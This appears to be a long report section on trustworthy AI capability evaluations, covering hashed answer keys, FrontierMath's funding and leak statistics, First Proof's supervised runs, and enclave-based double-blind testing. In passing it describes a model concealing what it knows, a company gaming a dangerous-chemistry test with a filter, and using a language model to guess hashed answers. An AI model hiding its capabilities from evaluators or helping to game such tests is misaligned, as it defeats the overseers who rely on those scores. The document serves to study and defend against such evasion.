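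*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) is an early proposal for publishing a test with hashed answers, so that anyone can measure what a model knows about subjects such as bioterrorism without publishing a dangerous answer key. Experts write questions with short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, and hash each answer together with its question. An auditor sends only the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts' hashes match, and so can remove doubtful answers without reading any of them. Anyone can then check a model's answer by hashing it in the same way and comparing the result with the published hash.

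This design has no secret nonce, because a secret would prevent people from checking their own answers. Instead, the public question serves as a salt, a string that makes the same answer hash differently for different questions. The salt prevents attackers from reusing precomputed lists of hashes, called rainbow tables, but they can still guess answers to one question at a time. Bricman therefore uses a deliberately slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one core of a consumer processor. A million guesses would take almost two years on one core but only about 17 hours on a thousand, so the answers also have to be hard to guess.

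An attacker can shorten the search by asking a language model for likely answers and trying those first. Bricman concedes that the slow hash and the salt are the only defences against this, but argues that a model which finds the answer in a few tries already had some of the knowledge. An attacker could also train a model by rewarding it for every match, although each check takes a lot of computation and a close answer earns no reward. The questions are public, so they may also draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests mixing in less sensitive questions as decoys, but if only a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90 per cent while missing every sensitive one.

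Hashing does nothing about a model that conceals what it knows or a developer who lies about the score. Bricman accepts that the method is useful only to people who sincerely want to learn about models they have direct access to. The group of six has to persuade readers who doubt its sincerity, so secret nonces and a promise to open the items later suit it better. (The mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of research-level problems, posted encrypted answers for much the same reason.)

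### What a seal leaves open

Opening an item shows readers that it has not changed since it was sealed, but not whether anyone saw it beforehand, whether the answer is right, or whether the items fairly represent the skill being tested. For example, the group could write 1,000 questions, try them all on the model, seal the 200 it answers best, and later open every one without a mismatch.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The group of six could publish the list of topics, the number of questions on each, and the rule by which it picked 200 questions from a larger pool. When it released some of the questions, readers could compare them with the description. Publishing a few sample questions would also help, as long as the group left them out of the score.

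Readers would not learn from a seal or a public design who has already seen the questions. They depend on the evaluator to disclose that, and the best-known case in AI evaluation was about disclosures that came late.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of the group's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions except for a held-out portion. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.

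Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a partner, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after mathematicians and others had raised concerns. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, so it does not fully explain why they weren't told. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu as saying that the organisation "should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership from the start.

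In a statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, and noted that OpenAI employees had publicly described them as "strongly held out". Nothing public shows that OpenAI broke its promise. But outsiders can't check an unwritten agreement, and a ban on training would still allow other uses. For example, a company could compare ten versions of a model on the problems and release the one that scored best.

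The better safeguard was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its clarification, so the set could not have been used to check the score OpenAI announced for o3 in December.

That score was about 25 per cent. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but there are several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, and notes that OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. The public o3 also differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December. A leak explains the gap less well, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of Epoch's 290 problems, so a model that had memorised them should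 have done well on both tests.

By early 2026 Epoch had added a harder group of research-level problems, called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division of the private problems at that point:

| Part of FrontierMath | Private problems | OpenAI had the statements | OpenAI had the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

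Secrecy had not ensured that FrontierMath's answers were right, and a seal on the first version would have certified the faulty answers along with the good ones. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, which together made up 42 per cent of the original 350.

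Corrections on that scale also show why an evaluator needs a procedure for changing sealed items. The group of six could publish a new root, keep the old one in its log, show an outsider both versions of each changed item, and rescore every model it had tested. The outsider could then tell an honest repair from the deletion of twelve items the model had failed. Epoch left the first version's page online with its list of changes. The repairs raised scores for all models and left their ranking largely unchanged, which is some evidence that they did not favour the company that paid for the test.

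OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the second version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported the highest scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent on Tier 4. The difference is about four of the 41 private problems now in Tier 4. Anthropic's model had already solved nearly nine in ten without OpenAI's access, so a very high score can't have required inside knowledge of the problems.

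### How large a leak a held-out set can detect

A held-out set works by comparison. If a model has learned the answers to the questions its developer saw, it should do worse on equally hard questions that the developer didn't see. Small sets make this a blunt instrument. If a model's true score is p and the held-out set has n items, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

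At a true score of 50 per cent, this gives:

| Held-out items | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points |
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 400 | 5 points |

Suppose a leak raised a model's score on the exposed questions from 50 to 60 per cent. Its score on 50 held-out questions would average 50 per cent but could easily fall anywhere from 36 to 64 by chance, so nobody could tell that there had been a leak. Even a leak worth 14 points would be detected only about half the time. These figures treat the score on the exposed questions as exact. If the group of six compared 150 exposed questions with 50 held-out ones, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points.

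On FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of those whose solutions it lacked. Epoch AI rightly calls the difference statistically insignificant, since its margin of error is about 15 points, but a modest leak would produce a similar difference. OpenAI also had the statements of the problems whose solutions it lacked, so the comparison can detect a leak of Epoch's solutions but could miss the effect of people or other models at the company solving the problems themselves.

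In Tier 4, by contrast, three OpenAI models did better on the 20 held-out problems, for which OpenAI had neither statements nor solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of these and 5 of the 28 exposed problems, and concludes that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55 per cent on the held-out problems and 25 per cent on the exposed ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the older GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, five of them held out.

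That is reassuring, but less so than it looks. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the held-out problems may be easier. In that case, a leak could have raised a model's score on the exposed problems by ten or fifteen points and still left it below its score on the held-out ones. The results of three models from one company on the same 48 problems aren't enough to tell. Testing models from other companies could settle it, because their developers had neither group. If those models also scored about 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap would come from the problems' difficulty. If their gap was much larger than that of OpenAI's models, it would be reasonable to suspect a leak.

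The group of six can avoid some of this trouble by drawing its held-out questions at random from the finished test and sealing them in a separate tree before the company receives the rest. The random draw makes the held-out and released questions about equally hard on average, and the separate seal stops the group from choosing which questions to call "held out" after seeing the answers.

Running the test also makes the set less useful for later tests, because the company can then work out the answers to the held-out questions. If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can use another host, as Epoch did for security reasons when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the hosting service Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own service. For a closed model, the evaluator needs new questions, a promise from the company not to keep the old ones, or hardware that hides the questions from the company.

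### Who keeps the questions

An evaluator that keeps its own test can run it at any time and correct it quickly, but it can also leak the questions by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 42 per cent of the papers reviewed, by using services whose terms allowed the provider to learn from users' input. The survey put the total at about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. When the evaluator depends on the company, readers also have to take the evaluator's word for the quality of questions they can't see.

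Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India propose letting an auditor inspect part of the private test set. The owner first publishes a commitment to every item. The auditor then picks items at random, the owner opens them, and the auditor judges each one good or bad. Because the owner has already committed to every item, it can't swap in better ones after learning which the auditor picked. If 5 per cent of a large test is bad, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items are all good is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. An auditor who finds no bad items among 100 can therefore be fairly sure that at least 95 per cent of the test is good.

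For the group of six, 100 items would be half the test. If ten of its 200 questions were bad, an auditor who opened 20 would miss all ten about a third of the time, and one who opened 50 would miss them about 5 per cent of the time. A smaller sample is enough to catch a very poor test. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 42 per cent of its problems, so an auditor who drew ten would have had only about a 0.4 per cent chance of drawing no flawed ones. Recognising the errors would have been harder. Expert mathematicians had already vetted those problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve, so an audit depends at least as much on the auditor's competence as on the size of the sample.

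The owner could also show the auditor a good test and use a different one for the evaluation. Rajore and colleagues point out that auditors and model developers must therefore have the same commitment, and that the owner must prove that the evaluation used the items it commits to. If the owner later publishes the whole test, readers can check the recorded questions against it. While the items stay secret, the proof requires more complex cryptography or special hardware.

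A public body can hold the test questions instead. NIST has done this for years in face recognition. According to Truong and colleagues, it tests every vendor's software on data that the vendors never receive, often keeps the data secret afterwards, and publishes detailed results. In July 2026 NIST (2026) extended the approach with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. Data providers submit a private dataset and a task, model providers submit their systems, and NIST tests the systems in a closed environment as a neutral third party. It publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

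Such a body prevents the evaluator from quietly changing the questions and the developer from receiving them. But AITE launched with only three tests and results from one model, and how fast it grows depends on NIST's capacity and on how many outsiders take part. The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video, whereas a lab-affiliated evaluator is likely to report on coding or weapons-related questions. Participation is voluntary, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few datasets should not be expected to carry over to new ones. A dataset's supplier may also still have a copy, so readers need to know who supplied it.

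In the meantime, the group of six could give a sealed copy of its questions and nonces to an auditor whom the company does not pay. A commitment scheme doesn't ensure that the group will open its items, but the auditor could open them if the group refused. Readers should count an item that the group refuses to open, or can't open because it has lost the nonce, as a failed check.

### When to open and retire items

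Opening an item lets every reader check its answer, but developers can then train on it, so it is no longer useful for testing. If an evaluator never opens any items, readers have to trust it indefinitely. Opening all of them after each run would mean writing a new test every time. The group of six could open and retire 50 of its 200 questions after each yearly run, then seal 50 new ones. The other 150 would carry over so that scores could be compared from one year to the next. The group shouldn't choose which 50 to open, because it would be tempted to pick its best ones.

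Some questions should stay secret even after they are retired. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain answers that nobody should publish, so an auditor with the right clearance has to inspect it on the public's behalf. Other questions need to be retired early. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that cut out much of the work. Nobody had leaked the problem, but it no longer measured what its author had intended.

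A test that the best models have nearly mastered is a good candidate for full release, because it has little left to measure and readers could examine all of it. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has reached that point, with a reported score of 98 per cent. But under the terms Epoch disclosed, it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI commissioned. An evaluator that seals a test should therefore make sure its contract lets it publish the test later.

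Epoch has since built tests that have no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 public problems, still unsolved in August 2026, that AI systems must prove or disprove in the proof-checking language Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of unsolved problems, whose solutions a program can check. Epoch owns this set outright and retires each problem once somebody solves it, but it sells access to the checking programs. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer can privately check as many attempts as it likes, while Epoch gives each model four tries per problem.

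## Who runs the test: sealed answers and supervised runs in First Proof

Sealing a test protects its questions and answers, but whoever gives the model the questions can still help it answer them. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, has tried two approaches to this problem. In February 2026 the organisers sealed their answers and let anyone run the test. In June, largely the same organisers ran the test themselves.

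### February: open to anyone

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research, each of which they had already answered with an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. They encrypted the proofs on 5 February and released them on 13 February. In the meantime, they invited anyone to try the questions with any AI system. They asked for complete transcripts but enforced no rules, and they didn't grade the entries.

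The encrypted proofs showed that the organisers had settled their answers before they saw anyone else's. An expert still has to read each submitted proof, because a theorem can have many proofs, whereas numerical answers could mostly have been marked by checking them against the sealed ones. The sealed proof also may not be the best. Question 10 asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations, and the best AI answer in the organisers' own trials needed less computation than theirs.

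The questions were less well protected than the answers. The organisers had tried them on chatbots from Google and OpenAI with training on their chats switched off, but they knew Google would keep the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. A short sketch of the proof for Question 1 had also been on its author's homepage for some time, and ChatGPT found it and cited it as a detailed proof.

According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten problems. The model first solved Problems 9 and 10, which chatbots had also solved in the organisers' trials. As training continued, it solved at least three more, by the company's estimate. After feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had at first counted Problem 2 among the likely successes, but changed its mind after reading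 the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI described the human supervision as "limited". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising. They asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented, and they set up exchanges between it and ChatGPT to check and format the work. For some problems they also picked the best of a few attempts, which can raise a score even if nobody gives a hint. The result then measures the model and the person together, because the person has to recognise the best proof.

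OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like". It published all ten attempts and later added sample prompts meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the models. The samples are less useful than the transcripts the organisers had asked for, because readers can't tell from them how much a particular proof depended on a hint.

*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a blog host's introduction to an essay by the organiser Tamara Kolda, goes too far in calling OpenAI's suggestions "strictly against the rules of the project", because the organisers enforced no rules for that batch. But they had wanted to find out what AI could do without an expert's help, and OpenAI's entry couldn't show that. OpenAI wasn't the only entrant to involve people. The same post quotes the journalist Joseph Howlett, who reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong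 dialogues that mathematicians had checked.

Correctness was also hard to settle. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares two answers to Problem 7 from the AI system Aletheia. One is valid, while the other has a well-hidden error in its first half, which the second half depends on. The researchers' automated checker, which used GPT-5.4, had difficulty proving that this was an error. The problem also relied on a convention that specialists take for granted, so a checker from outside the field might have reported a flaw that wasn't there.

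### June: the organisers run the systems

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems for *First Proof Second Batch*, each with an unpublished proof of up to eight pages. They told contributors to try the problems only on AI services that would not retain the data. They accepted four entrants: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check it. The harnesses came from academic teams, with ProofCouncil from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, Momus from Princeton and the third from UCLA.

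The same conditions applied to all four. A system could use only publicly available models. It had to take all ten problems at once and return its solutions within 24 hours, with no further input from anyone. It also had to log its use of the models, and its developers had to let First Proof publish the code, logs and output.

For each harness, the organisers started a fresh machine on their own Amazon cloud account, copied in the code and the problems, and set the program running. When it finished or ran out of time, they collected the results and logs and shut the machine down. They blocked incoming connections from anyone but the operator, so a team member couldn't log in and offer a hint. Renting the machines cost less than $35 in total, while using the models cost from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to about $4,800 for UCLA's harness.

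The organisers rate the autonomy of the AI systems as "not verified" in February and "near-guaranteed" in June. The second rating seems fair for the academic teams, since anyone can now read their code. But every problem went to models on OpenAI's or Google's servers, where the organisers couldn't see what happened to it. A company could in principle have answered with a stronger model or had a person step in. Nothing suggests that one did, but ruling it out would take evidence from the company's machines.

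With only one supervised run, technical failures also affect the score. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from producing anything for Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem, which the editors rated essentially flawless, came from a separate retry. The Momus team reported that timeouts or similar faults had apparently corrupted at least four of its system's calls. The six-person group's plan allows one rerun if the connection fails. Applying a rule like that to every entrant would have treated the two systems alike on Problem 6.

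The choice of problems may have favoured some entrants too. Contributors had tried their problems beforehand on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and standard versions of ChatGPT, none of which solved any of the final ten. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was tested only on problems that model had already failed to solve. The other three relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers hadn't tried on the problems because OpenAI didn't offer it without data retention.

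### Grading without names

Nature called the June test the first to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, mostly by asking contributors for suggestions. They gave every solution a random animal name and assigned it to two or three referees, who met at Harvard to grade the solutions.

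Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two ratings counted as passes. If a proof contained an error, referees were to choose "minor" only when confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone having to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if it was badly written.

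Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this figure combines all four systems, so it isn't a score of 70 per cent for any of them. The editors passed ProofCouncil on six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness on five each, and Momus on one. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave the best result as "six or seven", presumably because of the missing answer to Problem 6.

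The referees caught errors that a quicker reading might have missed. On Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", which is a weaker condition, so the hardest step was left unproved. On Problem 4, it cited an earlier paper by the problem's contributor for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain and that was essentially the one it had been asked to prove.

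The blinding was incomplete. The editors knew which system each animal name stood for, and they combined the referees' reports into a single verdict. They published the reports and their own reasons, so readers can check whether a verdict departs from the reports. On Problem 2, one referee was shocked that a solution hadn't cited the referee's own paper, a remark that apparently identifies the referee as the person who set the problem. The solution still passed because missing citations couldn't lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions".

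Animal names also couldn't hide that every solution came from a machine. Three of the four systems relied mainly on an OpenAI model, so a referee who was generous to AI would have helped OpenAI without knowing whose proof it was. Including unfamiliar human proofs under similar names might have shown whether referees held machines to a different standard.

### Donations and unreleased models

The February project had no funding, and none of its organisers worked for or advised an AI company. By June, First Proof was a nonprofit foundation with unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and expected money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. It had sought donations from companies whose systems it was considering for the test.

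Abouzaid and colleagues used this money for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including a modest research grant for each referee. None of it went to pay the editors or the foundation's directors, so nobody who knew the systems' names was paid from the companies' donations. This division is sensible, but the foundation still has an interest in keeping its donors.

Contributors had to confirm that they would not work for AI companies, as employees or consultants, from March to September 2026. They knew both the problems and the proofs, so they were an obvious leak risk.

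Harvard FAS reports that the organisers also turned down offers to test unreleased models. They wanted to inform people about systems the public could use. Turning down the offers also made them less dependent on the companies, since they needed only the access any paying customer has. But it meant the June test couldn't check what OpenAI had reported in February about its internal model.

### October: a penalty for wrong answers

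First Proof (2026) published the third batch on 14 October. The organisers again allowed each system 24 hours and no human input, and brought in 30 reviewers. They raised the length limit for the known proofs to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives separate scores for correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work. Anthropic entered a harness called Siege, so both companies that had donated by June now had a system in the test. The batch also included the first entry built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

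| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | Yes |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | Yes |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | No |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | No |

Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and the organisers counted an average of at least 0.5 as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored zero. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's expected score only when it was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five. It gets no credit for declining in the headline count of correct answers, because a declined problem and a wrong proof both count as failures. A developer who cared only about that count would still have its system guess.

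The three systems with web search took the top three places, so the ranking partly reflects the tools each system had. Comparisons with June also need care. First Proof's announcement says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. OpenAI's model did go from five to seven, but ProofCouncil went from six to nine. The announcement therefore seems to count June's Problem 6 as solved by ProofCouncil, which had submitted nothing for it. The organisers had thought it plausible that the system would have solved that problem, and they may well be right, but the announcement doesn't mention the assumption.

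First Proof publishes its problems and solutions, so anyone can now run the third batch, but without the same safeguards. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports such a run by the developers of a system called Ansatz. They had a second language model compare Ansatz's results with the published answers, and they say this comparison does not replace a review of the proofs.

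### Comparing the three batches

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest known proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Models allowed | Any | Public only | Public only |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Blind, four categories | Blind, scores from −1 to 1 |

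Encrypting the answers in February showed that the organisers already had them, but it did not prevent people from helping the AI systems or graders from marking leniently. The organisers dealt with most of the problem of human help by running the systems themselves, and blind grading dealt with part of the problem of lenient marking.

OpenAI counted at least five likely successes in February, when its staff had helped, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five problems in June without help. We can't infer from these scores whether the help made a large difference or none, because the model and the problems were also different, the time had shrunk from a week to a day, and independent referees had replaced OpenAI's own assessment. To measure the effect of help, the organisers would need to have the same system attempt the same new problems twice, once run by its developers and once by the organisers.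 Referees could then mark both sets without knowing which was which.

The group of six could easily borrow much of the June design. It could give its code and questions to an outsider, who would run them on an account the group can't access. If the marking takes judgement, the group could mix in answers from another company's model under random labels, because markers would know whose answers they were reading if only one system were tested. Publishing the logs would be harder. First Proof can publish every log because it uses each problem only once, but the group wants to reuse 150 of its 200 questions the following year, so an outsider would have to read the logs for those questions in private.

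## Proving which model was tested and how the score was computed

First Proof's organisers couldn't see what answered their problems on OpenAI's or Google's servers, and anyone who tests a model through a company's online interface is in the same position. The company chooses the model's name and can later give the same name to a different model.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points to a tension between what makes a system sell and what makes it do well in an outside test, which gives a company an incentive to sell one version and submit another for testing. This argument is not evidence that any company has done so. Versions also differ for innocent reasons. For example, the o3 model that OpenAI released was not the version it had tested on FrontierMath. In either case, readers get a score for a model they can't use.

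The same paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. This works only if the company can't use the same identifier for two models, and a hash meets that requirement.

### Committing to a model

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, billions of them in a large language model, and the company stores them in ordinary files. It can commit to them just as the group commits to its pass mark, by publishing

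c = H(r ‖ W),

where W is the weights and r a nonce. It can't later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to.

The group opens its commitment by publishing the pass mark, but a company that treats its weights as a trade secret won't publish them to open its own. Somebody has to confirm, without seeing the weights W, that the model answering the questions has them. Sealed hardware or a zero-knowledge proof can do this.

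A commitment to the weights also leaves out much of what users experience. A company that wants a low score on a test of dangerous chemistry could run the committed weights behind a filter that blocks chemistry questions, then sell access to the same weights without the filter. The hash would match both times. The commitment should therefore also cover the filters, the standing instructions, the settings and the code that runs the model.

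If the company also adjusts the model next month, the hash will change, but nobody can tell from the new hash whether the adjustment was trivial. The group could therefore state in its report which hash the score belongs to and that the score lapses when the hash changes.

A commitment also does not oblige the company to serve the committed model to its customers. Enforcing that requires a further check each time somebody uses the product, or at least the possibility of one. Without it, the score is only known to apply to the committed model, which may not be the one customers use.

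### A run inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can attest to what it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains where these guarantees come from. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud operator who inspects the memory can't read it.

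For the group of six and the company, a run would go like this:

1. **Agreeing on the program.** Both sides settle on the software that will load the model, ask the questions and mark the answers. Each builds it from the source code and notes the hash. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file.
2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the lowest-level code up to the marking program. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
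3. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, a nonce from whoever requested the report, and a public key that the enclave has just created. The nonce shows that the report is new and not a copy from an earlier, honest run. The public key lets each side encrypt files that only this enclave can read.
4. **Loading.** Each side checks the signature and compares the measurements with its own hashes. If they all match, the company sends its encrypted weights and the group sends its encrypted questions and answers.
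5. **The run.** The program decrypts both sets of files, hashes them, puts every question to the model and marks the answers.
6. **Signed output.** The enclave releases the score with a signature and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

In symbols, the final signature is

σ = Sign<sub>k</sub>(P ‖ H(M) ‖ H(T) ‖ s),

where k is the signing key, P the measurements, M the model, T the test and s the score. A reader compares H(M) with the company's commitment and H(T) with the root of the hash tree that the group published when it sealed its questions. If somebody had swapped the model or dropped twelve questions, one of the two would not match.

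Nobody could hand-correct ten answers unless the program allowed it, but some programs would. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed its hash. The attestation identifies the program, but somebody still has to read the code to see what it allows. In an ordinary business deal, the two sides can do this themselves because each is guarding against the other. Readers of a lab-affiliated evaluator's report may suspect that the lab and the evaluator are cooperating, so they need the source code to be public or inspected by an outsider.

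Researchers have also broken this kind of hardware's protections more than once, so an attestation is strong evidence but not proof. Each attestation covers a single run, so a group could attest twenty runs and publish only one unless something forced it to reveal the rest.

### A prototype and what it cost

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version at Cambridge using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves had no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models, so the researchers compressed the model and ran it on an ordinary processor. They ran the compressed model outside the enclave for comparison, and the uncompressed model on a GPU. (A token is a word or a piece of one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.)

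| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's lower ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. If each of the group's 200 questions took 1,000 tokens, the enclave run would cost about $12 and take 30 hours, while the GPU run would cost 24 cents and take 17 minutes. A group with a corporate sponsor can afford $12, but the time would be a bigger problem with a larger model or longer answers.

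Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, since sealing the run only roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in sealing to cost as little as five times as much as an ordinary run. Trask and colleagues put the overhead on such GPUs below 5 per cent, but the figure comes from measurements by Nvidia, which makes the chips.

Compression also makes it unclear which model the score describes. The system can attest that it made the small model from the large one, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then deploy the large model based on the small one's audit. But the attestation doesn't show that the two models perform equally well. In their results, the two differed by 7.5 points on MMLU, though the amount of text each could take in also differed.

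The design's most useful check against substitution comes after the audit, when the company also serves its customers from an enclave. This enclave fetches the audit's attestation from a public log, hashes the weights the company loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the attestation. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the user's prompt and the reply. A user who got a harmful answer could take that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. However, the company would have to run its whole service on sealed hardware, and users would need software to check the signatures.

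### Google DeepMind's pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its models in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names four partners: the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. In one, AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and in the other, the Singapore institute used its own. Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had tried the same software in 2024, but only with public stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, which was very old by then, and Trask and colleagues add that the test had five rows of data.

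In this double-blind arrangement, the evaluators could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. MLCommons took its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

Both sides had private code as well as private data, which complicates the step where each side reads the program. Trask and colleagues' design lets a company hide parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve code it hasn't read. Google didn't fully achieve this in the pilot, because rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this, and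 AVERI accepted the arrangement.

That qualifies the announcement's flat statement that Google cannot see the test prompts. Nothing suggests that any prompts leaked, but AVERI was relying on Google's good faith for part of the code rather than on a check.

The technical report describes the hardware, the software, the types of prompt and the main weaknesses of the set-up. It omits the scores, the number of prompts, the attestation and a hash of the weights, and nothing in it links the model in the enclave to the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that customers use. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers on its own, gave Google a confidential report and took no payment. The pilot therefore gave AVERI a good deal of assurance but gave the public almost none that it could check for itself. That fits the pilot's purpose, which was to keep each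 side's secrets, but a published score would need more public evidence.

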